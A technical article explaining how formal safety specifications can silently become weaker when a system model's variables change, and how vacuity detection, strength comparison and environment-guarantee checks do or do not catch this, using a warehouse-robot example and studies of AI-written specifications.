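# Catching weakened formal specifications with vacuity detection and strength comparison

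## What does it mean for a safety specification to become weaker?

A formal specification defines, in a language with exact rules, which behaviours of a system are allowed. Formal verification means proving that the system can behave only in those ways. The proof is about a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, so the specification has to use that model's variables. When engineers split a variable in two, merge values they no longer need to tell apart, or keep a variable's name but change what it measures, somebody has to restate the specification in the new variables. The restated version may forbid less than the original.

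AI agents may end up doing this restating themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that revise formal models of their surroundings as they go. Its example is an agent that delivers packages in a warehouse. When a blocked corridor invalidates part of the agent's specification, a language model refines the specification, regenerates the program that models the warehouse, and submits that program for verification. The verifier checks the new program against the new specification, which does not establish that the new specification still forbids what the old one forbade.

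Much of the interest in such proofs comes from guaranteed safe AI, an approach that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that either proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, which must be detailed enough to express the specification. ARIA, a British public research agency, funds work in this direction. In its programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust concentrates in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to audit carefully.

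### Traces, specifications and a few symbols

A state gives every variable of the model a value at one instant. A trace is a sequence of states that represents one possible history of the system. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every execution as an infinite trace (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and defines a property as a set of traces. A property holds for a program if the set contains every trace that the program can produce. A specification is a property in this sense, so it allows the traces in its set and forbids all others.

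Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, is a compact notation for such sets. A formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first position. The symbols work as follows, where φ and ψ are any formulas.

- ¬φ (not) is true where φ is false. φ ∧ ψ (and) is true where both are true, φ ∨ ψ (or) where at least one is.
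- φ → ψ (implies) abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ, so it is true wherever φ is false.
- X φ (next) is true if φ is true at the following position.
- φ U ψ (until) is true if ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position from now until then.
- G φ (always) is true if φ is true now and at every later position. F φ (eventually) needs φ to be true only once, now or later.

Now take a warehouse robot whose model has two variables. The variable near is true when a person is within 2 metres, and speed has one of the values stopped, slow and fast. The specification is

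P = G(near → ¬fast)

or in words, the robot is never fast while a person is within 2 metres. The model has six possible states (near or not, times three speeds), and P forbids exactly one of them. A trace satisfies P if it never enters that state. Katoen (2019), in *Safety and Liveness Properties*, calls such a specification an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach, and points out that a system can easily satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. That is true of P: a robot that never leaves its charging bay complies perfectly.

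P is also a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's technical sense, meaning that it rules out some "bad thing" that would happen at an identifiable point and could not be undone. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important requirements on an AI system, whatever their logical form.

### Strength as a relation between sets

Let L(P) be the set of traces that satisfy a specification P. A new specification N is no weaker than P when P allows every trace that N allows, or L(N) ⊆ L(P). Any trace that N allows and P forbids is a counterexample to this inclusion.

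This is the usual definition. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, call one formula weaker than another if it admits a larger set of traces, provided both formulas are over the same set of variables, a condition that will matter below. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (2018) gives the logical counterpart, in which N is no weaker than P exactly when N → P is true of every trace, which a prover can check. The idea also applies beyond temporal logic over Boolean variables. Yang, Yin and Chen (2026), in *Compositional Temporal Specifications for Interaction Trees*, develop rules for strengthening and weakening specifications of programs that interact with their environment, where a specification stands for a set of finite and infinite traces of interactions.

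The formula G(near → (¬fast U ¬near)) is strictly stronger than P. It requires the robot, once a person is near, to stay out of fast until the person is gone, so every trace that satisfies it also satisfies P. But "until" also requires the person to leave eventually, so the formula forbids a harmless trace that P allows, in which somebody stands beside a parked robot forever. The formula G(near → X stopped), which requires the robot to be stopped one step after any step in which a person is near, is incomparable with P because neither set of traces contains the other. It allows a trace in which the robot is fast with a person beside it and stops a step later, which P forbids. P allows the robot to creep slowly past a person for ten steps, which this formula forbids. The formula therefore fails the test as a replacement for P, even though it sounds stricter.

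Logic does not rank incomparable specifications by how much harm they allow. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with a pump in a coal mine. One requirement turns the pump on when the water is high, and another keeps it off when there is methane. If high water and methane occur together, no controller can meet both requirements, so at least one must be weakened. Dropping the first and dropping the second leave incomparable specifications. Someone who knows that methane explodes would keep the second, but the formulas don't include that knowledge. The "no weaker" test is also a crude measure of safety because a specification that forbids every trace passes it against any P, even though such a specification is useless.

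Many safety requirements have the form "if A then B", written G(A → B) in temporal logic. Such a requirement forbids only the states in which A is true and B is false, so it becomes weaker when that set shrinks. This happens when B becomes easier to satisfy, and also when A becomes harder to satisfy, because the rule then applies in fewer states.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with both faults. A Java method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a contract for it, which amounts to an "if" clause about the input and a "then" clause about the result. The "then" clause is too loose because it accepts any capital letter as the result for a lowercase letter, so "a" could become "Q". The "if" clause is too narrow because it leaves out inputs such as "+" and "~" that the method handles correctly. Misu and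 colleagues call this clause too strong, which is true of the clause by itself, but it weakens the contract as a whole. OpenJML, a Java verifier, accepts the contract without errors.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a specification rests on assumptions about the environment. The mine-pump specification, for example, assumes that high water and methane never coincide. The whole specification is then one conditional, and every further assumption narrows its "if" clause. Georgescu and colleagues note that once an assumption fails in operation, the controller may do anything without violating what engineers proved about it.

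### Three revisions of the robot's model

Revision A splits near into near_front and near_rear. The candidate translation of P is G(near_front → ¬fast).

The model now has twelve states. Suppose that near used to cover people both in front of the robot and behind it. Then the old specification forbids the three states in which the robot is fast and somebody is in front, behind, or both. The candidate forbids only two of these. It allows the state in which the robot is fast and the only person nearby is behind it, which is dangerous if the robot can reverse. The "then" clause is unchanged, so the candidate is weaker only because its "if" clause is narrower. G((near_front ∨ near_rear) → ¬fast) would have forbidden all three states.

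Revision B merges slow and fast into a single value, moving, so P can no longer be written using fast. The new model is too coarse for an exact translation, because the state "near and moving" covers both a state that P allowed (near and slow) and one that P forbade (near and fast). Any translation has to treat the two alike. G(near → ¬moving) forbids both. It is no weaker than P, but it stops the robot whenever anyone comes within 2 metres, which may make it useless in a busy aisle. Any translation that lets the robot move near people at all also lets it move fast near them. The risk is that someone who needs a working robot will pick the lax translation without noticing that it was a choice.

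Revision C redefines near as "within 1 metre" and leaves the text of P unchanged. Having a person 1.5 metres from a fast robot violated P before the change but no longer does. Here too the "if" clause has narrowed, this time because the meaning of near changed. Comparing the two texts finds no difference. The definition of strength also gives the wrong answer if near and fast are treated as bare symbols, because the old and new formulas then allow the same traces and each implies the other. The condition that both formulas be over the same variables has to mean that the variables stand for the same quantities in the world. In revision C, near has the same name as before but a different meaning.

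### Why "proved" does not reveal the loss

Suppose every trace of the robot lies in L(P), so a verifier reports P as proved. If N is weaker than P, then L(N) contains all of L(P), including every trace of the robot, so the verifier will also report N as proved. As long as the model stays fixed, weakening a specification cannot turn a pass into a failure, although strengthening it can.

This makes the verifier's feedback lopsided. In revision B, an engineer who writes G(near → ¬moving) for a robot that creeps past people gets a failed proof and looks for the cause. If the engineer relaxes the formula until the proof succeeds, the verifier reports no problem, but it would also report none for a formula that forbids nothing. In practice the model changes along with the specification, so the new verdict is about a new model, but this doesn't reveal whether the specification became weaker. Dalrymple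 and colleagues formally define a verifier for a given specification as taking two inputs, the AI system's policy and the world model, so it doesn't receive the old specification for comparison.

Specifications that forbid almost nothing can pass verification. Misu and colleagues gathered 14,936 verified specifications of Java methods from template-based tools, dynamic analysis and language models, and 22.7% of them had no "then" clause about the method's result. Automatic repair can also weaken a specification, even if its author was careful. Georgescu and colleagues describe an earlier repair method applied to an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared bus. One requirement was that an inactive arbiter grants access to nobody. After the arbiter was observed going inactive, which violated an assumption, the repair replaced both the assumption and this requirement with "true", which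 every trace satisfies. A less drastic change to the assumption alone would have kept every requirement intact.

Weakening a specification may not cause harm immediately. After revision A, the warehouse robot probably still slows down for people behind it, because its engineers built it under the old rule. The protection is lost when someone submits a new controller that ignores people behind it, perhaps one retrained for faster deliveries, and the verifier passes it.

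### Weakened is different from vacuous

A specification can also pass for a reason unrelated to its strength. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* gives the standard example of "every request is eventually followed by a grant", or G(request → F grant), which holds in a system that never sends a request. The specification is vacuous in that system, meaning that some part of it makes no difference to whether it holds. Replacing "F grant" with anything, even "false", would give the same result. Model checkers, the programs that test a finite model against a temporal formula, can detect this automatically.

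Vacuity is a relation between a specification and a model, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes it. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a formula that requires a system to acknowledge a request within a time limit. The formula itself is not flawed, but it is vacuous on any system in which the request never occurs. Weakening, by contrast, is a relation between two specifications, so one can establish it without considering a particular system.

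In the robot example, vacuity and weakening can occur separately or together. The original P holds vacuously in a model of the night shift, because the warehouse is empty and near is never true, but the formula is unchanged and still forbids exactly what it did before. The candidate from revision A is not vacuous in a model of the day shift, where people walk in front of the robot and it slows down for them, because both parts of the formula affect the verdict. It is still weaker than P, because it does not protect a person behind the robot as P did. A translator working on revision B might write G(near → (stopped ∨ moving)), which is weaker than P and also holds vacuously in every model, since a robot is always either stopped or moving.

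## How does vacuity detection work?

The simplest kind of vacuity occurs when a specification's "if" clause, or antecedent, is never true. For example, G(request → X ack) requires an acknowledgement one step after every request, so it is vacuous in a model without requests. This is called antecedent failure, a name that Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) trace to Beatty and Bryant's *Formally Verifying a Microprocessor Using a Simulation Methodology* (1994).

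As Gurfinkel and Chechik point out, the environment alone satisfies the rule in such a model, so every system placed in that environment passes. On the warehouse's night shift, for example, P = G(near → ¬fast) holds even for a robot with no speed control.

Testing for antecedent failure takes one more run of the model checker, on G ¬request. If that passes too, the "if" clause never came true. But a specification can also hold trivially when its "if" clause does come true. Suppose the robot never goes faster than slow, either because a governor limits it or because whoever built the model left out the fast mode by mistake. Even if near is often true, P holds, but it would hold just as well if it didn't mention people. Checking whether the "if" clause ever comes true would not reveal this.

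### Replacing parts of a formula

In 1997 Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh gave a definition that covers both cases, and they published a fuller account in 2001. A part ψ of a formula φ does not affect φ in a model M if, whatever formula replaces ψ, M satisfies the resulting formula exactly when it satisfies φ. The formula φ is vacuous in M if M satisfies φ and at least one part of φ does not affect it in M.

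Nobody can apply this definition by trying every replacement formula, because there are infinitely many. For example, one could replace ¬fast with stopped, X stopped, or "slow until stopped". Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed in 1999 (with a journal version in 2003) that a single replacement per part is enough. The part's polarity determines which replacement to use.

A part is positive if it is inside an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. An "if" clause counts as one negation, because φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ. In P, near is therefore negative. The part ¬fast is positive, and the fast inside it is negative.

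Suppose a formula α implies a formula β at every position of every trace. How does replacing α with β affect the whole formula?

1. Under ∧, ∨, X, G, F and U, the direction of the implication stays the same. If G α is true somewhere, then α is true from there on, so β is too, and G β is true. If χ U α is true, then α comes true at some point and χ holds until that point. Since β is true there as well, χ U β is true. The other operators work the same way.
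2. Under ¬, the direction reverses. Wherever ¬β is true, β is false, so α must be false, and ¬α is true. Hence ¬β implies ¬α.
3. Between the part and the whole formula, then, the direction reverses once per negation. If ψ is positive, φ[ψ ← α] implies φ[ψ ← β]. If ψ is negative, φ[ψ ← β] implies φ[ψ ← α].

The formula "false" implies every formula, so if ψ is a positive part of φ, then φ[ψ ← false] implies φ[ψ ← ξ] for every ξ. If M satisfies φ[ψ ← false], it also satisfies every other version, so ψ does not affect φ. If M satisfies φ but violates φ[ψ ← false], replacing ψ with "false" changes the verdict, so ψ does affect φ. Checking φ[ψ ← false] once is enough in both cases. For a negative part, the same argument works with "true", which every formula implies. Both replacements are usually written φ[ψ ← ⊥], where ⊥ means "false" in a positive place and "true" in a negative one.

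The formula φ[ψ ← ⊥] allows only traces that φ also allows, so it is at least as strong as φ. A vacuity check therefore strengthens the specification and tests whether the model still passes. Purandare and Somenzi (2002) describe the technique the same way in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, as a search for properties that hold and that one could strengthen without making them fail.

Checking each part takes at most one extra model-checking run. In practice, a tool can test only the individual variables, because replacing a larger part by ⊥ is at least as drastic as replacing any one variable inside it. If every single-variable replacement makes the formula fail, the larger replacements will too.

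The argument depends on each part having one polarity, and some don't. The formula a ↔ b ("a exactly when b") abbreviates (a → b) ∧ (b → a), in which a is negative in one place and positive in the other. The same happens when a variable occurs several times and all its occurrences are replaced together. Trying both constants is then not enough. For example, (G near) ∨ (G ¬near) requires near to be always true or always false. Replacing near with "true" throughout gives a formula that always holds, and so does replacing it with "false", even though near matters. *Regular Vacuity* (2005) avoids this mistake by replacing the part with a fresh variable x and treating the part as having no effect only if the formula holds however x behaves. A tool can check this by adding x to the model as an unconstrained input. An x that is true at first and false later violates (G x) ∨ (G ¬x), so near does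 affect the formula.

### The robot's specification on three models

P contains two variables, both negative, so the check puts "true" in place of each in turn:

P[near ← true] = G(true → ¬fast), which simplifies to G ¬fast

P[fast ← true] = G(near → ¬true), which simplifies to G ¬near

The model checker runs two rules, each much stronger than P, on every model in which P has passed. The first is that the robot is never fast, and the second is that nobody ever comes near it.

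| Model | G ¬fast | G ¬near | Result for P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift, nobody near | fails | passes | vacuous: fast makes no difference |
| Day shift, robot slows for people | fails | fails | not vacuous |
| Day shift, governor keeps robot at slow or below | passes | fails | vacuous: near makes no difference |

On the night shift, the robot speeds through empty aisles, so G ¬fast fails but G ¬near passes. P would therefore hold whatever limit the engineer had written after the arrow. The check flags fast as the irrelevant part, but the cause is that near is never true, so someone still has to trace the report back to the fault. On the day shift, both stronger rules fail because the robot is fast in some traces and a person is near in some traces. P holds only because the two never happen at the same time.

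Someone still has to find the cause of a reported vacuity, as the governed robot shows. The real robot may have a fast mode that the model leaves out, which would make the proof of little use. Or the governor may be real, in which case the model is right and the robot does better than P requires.

### Interesting witnesses

When a formula fails, a model checker prints a trace of the model that violates it. That trace is usually evidence of a bug, but in a vacuity check it is evidence that the specification does not hold vacuously. On the day shift, the check of G ¬near might fail with a trace in which the robot drives fast in an empty aisle, slows down, and passes a person at slow speed. This trace violates G ¬near but satisfies P, because P holds on every trace of the model, and it includes a situation where the speed limit applies. Beer and colleagues call such a trace an interesting witness,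 and the vacuity check produces it with no extra work.

An engineer can read the witness to check whether the system complies as intended. P would also hold if the robot stopped the first time it encountered a person and never moved again. The verdict would be "passed, not vacuous" in both cases, but a trace in which the robot never moves again would look wrong to anyone who knows the warehouse.

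Kupferman and Vardi ask for more from a witness. It should show every part of the formula mattering in a single trace, which means that it satisfies φ and violates φ[ψ ← ⊥] for every part ψ. For P this comes to

P ∧ F near ∧ F fast

or in words, the robot obeys the rule, somebody comes near at some time, and the robot is fast at some time. To find such a trace, the tool asks the model checker to prove that no trace of the model satisfies this formula, and the trace that refutes the proof is the witness. There may be none, even for a specification that is not vacuous. Imagine a warehouse that on some days is closed to people, so that the robot drives fast, and on other days is so full of them that it never gets beyond slow. Each variable in P affects the verdict thanks to one kind of day, but no single trace shows both.

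### How often does it find something?

Beer and colleagues reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Among the formulas that passed non-vacuously, reading the interesting witness exposed a problem in about 10%. These are round figures from one company's first runs, when models and specifications are roughest.

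IBM's original check was also quite coarse. Purandare and Somenzi explain that it made one replacement per formula. In an implication, it usually replaced the core of the "then" clause with "false", which is close to checking whether the "if" clause ever comes true. A formula seldom passes after such a drastic change unless something is badly wrong, but the check misses smaller faults.

Purandare and Somenzi give the example of a floating-point multiplier, with a formula of roughly this form:

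G(start ∧ valid(x) ∧ valid(y) → valid(z))

Here x and y are the inputs, z is the result, and "valid" excludes a class of very small numbers that the model does not implement. IBM's method reported no problem because the "if" clause comes true in the first clock cycle. Replacing the variables one at a time gave 24 stronger formulas, of which 20 passed. Tracing the reasons revealed an input that the model's environment never set and a result whose exponent could have the wrong top bit because of overflow. Also, valid(z) held for all inputs, so the specification could be strengthened by dropping its "if" clause.

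Across 588 formulas on 88 models, the thorough check found 100 formulas that passed vacuously. IBM's method, which applied to 411 of the formulas, found 34. In most cases, the thorough check took about as long as plain model checking, because its algorithm evaluates a formula and all its replacements in one pass and reuses intermediate results.

Some of the vacuous passes that Purandare and Somenzi's check reported were not useful. In one of their models, philosophers share chopsticks, and the specification forbids two neighbours to hold the same one. The formula expresses holding the right chopstick as being in the state "right" or the state "both", while the model stores this in a single bit. The check reported vacuous passes because a shorter formula about the bits would be enough. The two formulas are equivalent, so switching to the shorter one would not have improved the verification.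 Purandare and Somenzi call such reports noise and consider them an acceptable drawback.

Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015), in *Vacuity in practice*, note that people who verify real systems do not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. They also note that some definitions of vacuity need slow algorithms, so users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. Ben-David was one of the four people at IBM who had earlier found that vacuous passes always indicated a problem. I think the two statements are compatible, because the definitions of vacuity had since become much broader than the one behind IBM's single-replacement test.

 

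Their answer is a narrower test. Temporal antecedent failure, which *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007) introduced, extends antecedent failure to "if" clauses that unfold over several steps. Consider a rule that the robot must be stopped once a person has been near for two steps in a row:

G((near ∧ X near) → X X stopped)

In a model where everybody moves away after one step, "near" comes true but the whole "if" clause never does, so the demand to stop never takes effect. This is called temporal antecedent failure. The governed robot does not have this failure, because people do come near it. Ben-David and colleagues report that, in their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. Detecting it adds very little running time, because a model checker already translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows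 each trace and checks it for violations, and that automaton also provides the information about vacuity.

The narrower test misses some real faults. In the multiplier, the "if" clause did come true, so a test for antecedent failure would have missed the unset input and the overflow. Which test is better depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with losing an hour to a harmless report. *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) also argues that the usual definitions are too broad, but its alternative treats vacuity as a defect in the model checker's justification for its verdict, and so looks for it in the proof.

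Current tools still use the simple test. Certora's *Checking Specifications*, part of the documentation for a verifier of blockchain programs, describes a check that appends "assert false" to every rule. If the rule still passes, no input reaches its assertions. In one example, a rule assumes that address 0 has a balance of zero, but the program rejects any query about address 0, so the rule has no possible starting state. Certora adds that vacuity in real projects often comes from a combination of assumptions that are each harmless alone, and that passing the check is not a good measure of how much a specification covers.

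### Vacuity without a model

All these tests need a model in which the specification already holds. Someone who writes the specification first, perhaps so that a program can synthesise the system from it, has no such model. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues adapt the test by comparing the formula with a simplified version of itself. They call a formula φ inherently vacuous if replacing some part ψ with a variable x, and requiring the result to hold however x behaves, gives a formula equivalent to φ.

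Their first example is

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

which requires a grant to follow eventually when the system is busy, and also when it isn't. Whether it is busy makes no difference, and the formula amounts to G F grant. The lax rule from revision B of the robot's model, G(near → (stopped ∨ moving)), is inherently vacuous too, provided the tool knows that the robot is always in one of the two states.

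To establish the equivalence, the tool only has to check that φ implies the version with x, because the reverse implication always holds. It searches for a trace that satisfies φ and violates φ[ψ ← x]. If there is no such trace, ψ is superfluous. For linear temporal logic, this check takes memory polynomial in the length of the formula, the same bound as for deciding whether any trace satisfies the formula.

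This definition covers every formula that is vacuous in all the models that satisfy it, because Fisman and colleagues prove that such a formula must have one part that never matters in any of them. Suppose instead that every part of a formula φ matters in some model that satisfies φ. Together, these models can be treated as a single model with several starting points. The combined model satisfies φ, and every part of φ matters somewhere in it, so φ is not vacuous in that model.

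Inherent vacuity often comes from a mistake in writing the formula. To express "once the error signal is on, it stays on forever", a beginner might write G(error → (error U error)) instead of G(error → G error). But "error U error" is true whenever error is true, so a model checker would pass the beginner's formula on every system. The test for inherent vacuity flags it before any system exists.

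A formula is also redundant if the other formulas in the specification imply it. If the robot's specification contained both P and G(near → stopped), for example, P would be redundant, since a stopped robot is not fast. In the specification of a real hardware block, 9 of the 17 formulas in one set were redundant. Hana Chockler and Ofer Strichman studied this kind of redundancy before Fisman and colleagues, who credit them with the idea of "vacuity without design".

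That doesn't always mean somebody should delete it. Fisman and colleagues describe a specification that has the same requirement separately for each of two modes of operation, and a rule that the system is always in one of them. A single formula could replace the two, but an engineer may want to keep them apart in case the modes later need different treatment or a third mode appears. Likewise, an engineer may want to keep P because it would still prevent the robot from driving fast near people if somebody later relaxed the rule about stopping.

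For synthesis, it also matters who controls which variable. Fisman and colleagues consider this formula, in which the environment sets busy and the system sets grant:

G(busy → F(grant ∧ ¬busy)) ∨ G F grant

No system can guarantee the first half, because the environment may stay busy forever. For the purpose of choosing a system, the formula is therefore equivalent to G F grant, although the two allow different sets of traces. Checking for this kind of vacuity can take doubly exponential time, as can deciding whether any system can meet the specification.

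### Vacuity checks on specifications that AI writes

A vacuity check is a natural way to filter the specifications that language models produce in bulk. In *LASA*, Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write security properties for eight hardware designs. They judged 377 of the 450 properties relevant and correct, and a vacuity check then removed 20 of those, leaving 357.

However, the prompts in the paper's appendix show that a language model did this check, not a model checker. The language model received nine "vacuity rules" and judged its own properties against them. The rules are theorems from the literature on vacuity, and several concern computational complexity. One, for example, states that deciding whether an interesting witness exists is PSPACE-complete, which is not something an individual property can satisfy or violate. The figure of 357 therefore rests on the language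 model's judgment, and it is hard to say how many of those properties Kupferman and Vardi's test would have flagged.

One of the rejected properties requires a certain counter to go down by one at the next step whenever it is above 1. Ankireddy and colleagues call the property potentially vacuous because the counter might be stuck at 0 or 1. That opinion leaves open whether the counter is stuck in the actual design, which a model checker could settle by searching for a reachable state in which the counter is above 1.

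Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, use a language model to judge whether specifications are vacuous. They built a benchmark of specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, from 108 open-source software libraries. They count a specification as vacuous if it is trivial or unrelated to its function. An AI system has yet to write the program that the specification constrains, so this is closer to inherent vacuity than to vacuity in a model. The reviewing model follows explicit rules that a specification should depend on the functions the AI system has to write, and should not be a tautology, repeat another statement or be provable with Lean's simplest proof commands. It then gives a score from 1 to 5.

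A tool could enforce the rule about simple proof commands by running them. The rule about dependence resembles the replacement test, but applies to a function instead of part of a formula. When vacuity is only part of a score, though, strong results elsewhere can offset it. Li and colleagues average the review score with the share of deliberately altered programs that the specification rejects, and admit a task if the average reaches 80%. A task whose specification rejects every altered program can therefore be admitted with a review score of 3 out of 5. Across the benchmark, the average was 82.7% for the review score and 98.6% for rejecting altered programs.

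## Can a vacuity check reveal that a specification became weaker?

Only in special cases, because the old specification never enters the check. Revision A of the robot's model, which splits near into near_front and near_rear, gives two translations of P = G(near → ¬fast) on which to try this:

Q = G((near_front ∨ near_rear) → ¬fast)

N = G(near_front → ¬fast)

If near used to cover people on both sides of the robot, Q forbids exactly what P forbade, and N forbids less. Each of them can hold vacuously or not:

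| | Day shift: people about, robot slows for them | Night shift: nobody near |
|---|---|---|
| Q, no weaker than P | not vacuous | vacuous |
| N, weaker than P | not vacuous | vacuous |

The row depends only on the formula, and here the column depends only on the model. A vacuity check can establish the column.

### A weaker specification that passes every vacuity test

Suppose that people sometimes stand in front of the robot, that the robot sometimes drives fast, and that N holds. The tests from the previous section give these results for N:

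1. Replacing near_front by "true" gives G ¬fast. This fails because the robot sometimes drives fast, so near_front matters.
2. Replacing fast by "true" gives G ¬near_front. This fails because people sometimes stand in front, so fast matters. The same run rules out antecedent failure.
3. An interesting witness for both variables is a trace that satisfies N ∧ F near_front ∧ F fast. The model has one if the robot can speed down an empty aisle and later slow down for a person ahead.
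4. For N to be inherently vacuous, it would have to be equivalent to one of the stronger formulas that the replacements produce. It isn't, since N allows traces that each of them forbids.

None of these results depends on how the robot behaves when people are behind it. If the robot in the model reverses towards them at speed, N still passes non-vacuously.

A more sophisticated vacuity test would not help if it still took only the new specification and the new model as inputs. Consider a second warehouse, where the old robot could not reverse and the variable near always meant "a person in front". There, N is an exact translation. The new specification and model can be identical in both warehouses, so any check that uses only those two inputs must return the same answer for both, even though the specification became weaker only in the first.

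Recent work on hardware specifications written by language models treats vacuity and weakness separately. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) lists eight ways a proof can falsely certify a requirement. Vacuity is one, and another is a set of properties too weak to detect a change in the design. Each has its own check, and the check for weakness alters the design. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026) likewise describes vacuity as only one way a generated property can be weak.

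The opposite error is to treat a vacuity report as evidence of a bad translation. Q is vacuous on the night shift, and also on the day shift if a governor keeps the robot at slow or below, but nothing is wrong with Q in either case. *Finding Environment Guarantees* (Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, 2007) gives a similar example, in which a rule requires a traffic light to turn green eventually after a car trips a sensor. The rule is vacuous for a controller that turns the light green at regular intervals, because the sensor makes no difference, but the people who commissioned the rule may have wanted to leave room for a smarter controller. The paper adds that a property often stays fixed from one release to the next once everybody involved has agreed on it, so engineers are reluctant to change it in response to a vacuity report.

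### Triggers that can no longer occur

Vacuity checks do detect one loss that is common when variables change, an "if" clause that never comes true in the new model. Suppose the engineer carries out revision A but forgets to update the specification. The new model still declares near, but nothing sets it, so it is always false. P passes, and so does G ¬near, which exposes the mistake. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) lists mismatched signal names, inactive "if" clauses and environments with too many constraints as causes of vacuous proofs. It proposes sending the vacuous properties back to a language model for repair. In the robot's case, replacing near with near_front would remove the vacuity and leave N, so a vacuity check that reports nothing after a repair is poor evidence that the repair was right.

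The same test can catch revision C, which redefines near as "within 1 metre" instead of "within 2 metres". If a barrier keeps people at least 1.2 metres from the robot's lane, near is never true in the new model, and the check reports this. Without the barrier, people will sometimes come within 1 metre, so the check reports nothing, even though a person 1.5 metres away is no longer protected. The check detects a narrowed trigger only if the trigger never occurs.

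How the engineer writes the formula also matters. Suppose whoever built the new model forgot that people can walk behind the robot, so near_rear is never true. Q is not vacuous in this model. Replacing near_rear by "true" gives G ¬fast, which fails, and replacing fast by "true" gives G ¬(near_front ∨ near_rear), which fails because people do stand in front. Now split Q into an equivalent pair of rules:

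G(near_front → ¬fast) ∧ G(near_rear → ¬fast)

Replacing fast with "true" in only the second rule gives G(near_front → ¬fast) ∧ G ¬near_rear. This formula passes, so near_rear never holds and the check reports that the second rule is vacuously satisfied. Replacing both occurrences of fast at once would not have revealed this.

For such reasons, Armoni, Fix and colleagues, in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (2003), recommend testing each occurrence of a part separately as well as all its occurrences together. In one of Intel's designs, a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed a signal at a constant value, and only testing the occurrences separately revealed the error. They found vacuity checks effective mostly when engineers had removed something important while pruning the model or adding assumptions to make verification feasible. It is easy to make the same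 mistake when revising the variables.

A thorough vacuity check can be slow. For one property of an Intel processor, the ordinary proof took about ten minutes, but checking four stronger versions of the property with the same tool took about four and a half hours. A second tool, which looks for short counterexamples, refuted all four in 25 seconds. The formulas tested in a vacuity check should fail if the specification is sound, so it makes sense to start with a tool that is good at finding failures.

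An "if" clause can also be impossible because its conditions contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a formal version of an entry in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work. The formal statement had passed as faithful in a comparison based on translating it back into ordinary language. A review of the proof then showed that two of the theorem's hypotheses contradicted each other, so the theorem applied to no cases. The project now replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory.

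### Guarantees that come from the environment model

A specification can lose its force without any change to its text if the model of the surroundings becomes so favourable that every system complies. Suppose the new warehouse model assumes that people step away from the robot at the moment it goes fast. Then Q holds for any robot, even one that ignores people. In effect, the engineers have proved only that Q holds if people always step aside in time. Q is still not vacuous, because people come near the robot in some traces and the robot is fast in others.

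Chechik and her co-authors call such a property an environment guarantee and describe a check for it. The steps are as follows.

1. Divide the model's variables into those that the component under test controls (here, speed) and those that belong to its environment (here, near_front and near_rear).
2. Delete the rules that determine the component's variables. These variables can now take any value at any step.
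3. Run the model checker again on the original specification. If it passes, the environment alone guarantees it.

A single run is enough for any specification that must hold on every trace, including all linear temporal logic formulas. The unconstrained component can do anything a particular component could, so a specification that holds for it holds for every component.

This test helps locate a fault when combined with a vacuity check. On the night shift, P is vacuous and an environment guarantee, so the cause is in the surroundings. With the governed robot, P is vacuous but fails once speed is unconstrained, so the cause is in the robot. A vacuity check alone does not distinguish these cases. Chechik and colleagues point out that the traffic-light rule is vacuous if a bug in the sensor model keeps the sensor off, and also if the controller never sets a flag that activates the sensor.

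They tried the check on an existing model of TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision and recommends climbing or descending. They treated the pilot's own aircraft as the component and the other aircraft as the environment. Four properties passed in the full model, and three of them still passed after the rules for the pilot's own aircraft were removed. One of the three was that advice must not switch directly from a faster climb to a faster descent. These three passed because the model had been simplified so far that the other aircraft determined the advice. The fourth property depended on the pilot's own aircraft, and a vacuity check flagged it. Each run without the component took 4 to 6 seconds, compared with 21 to 41 seconds for the full model, so an engineer could run this check before the main proof.

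Neither check detects a specification whose environment is too narrow but which still constrains the system. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, November 2026) describes such a case in the verification of software libraries. OSS-Verify, a project of Anthropic and its partner Theorem, starts from the short programs that libraries already use to test their code with random data. It turns each program into the theorem that the program never crashes, and has an AI agent prove it. The project covered 239 such programs in 123 libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues object that a test program like this usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, so the proof covers only one way of using the library.

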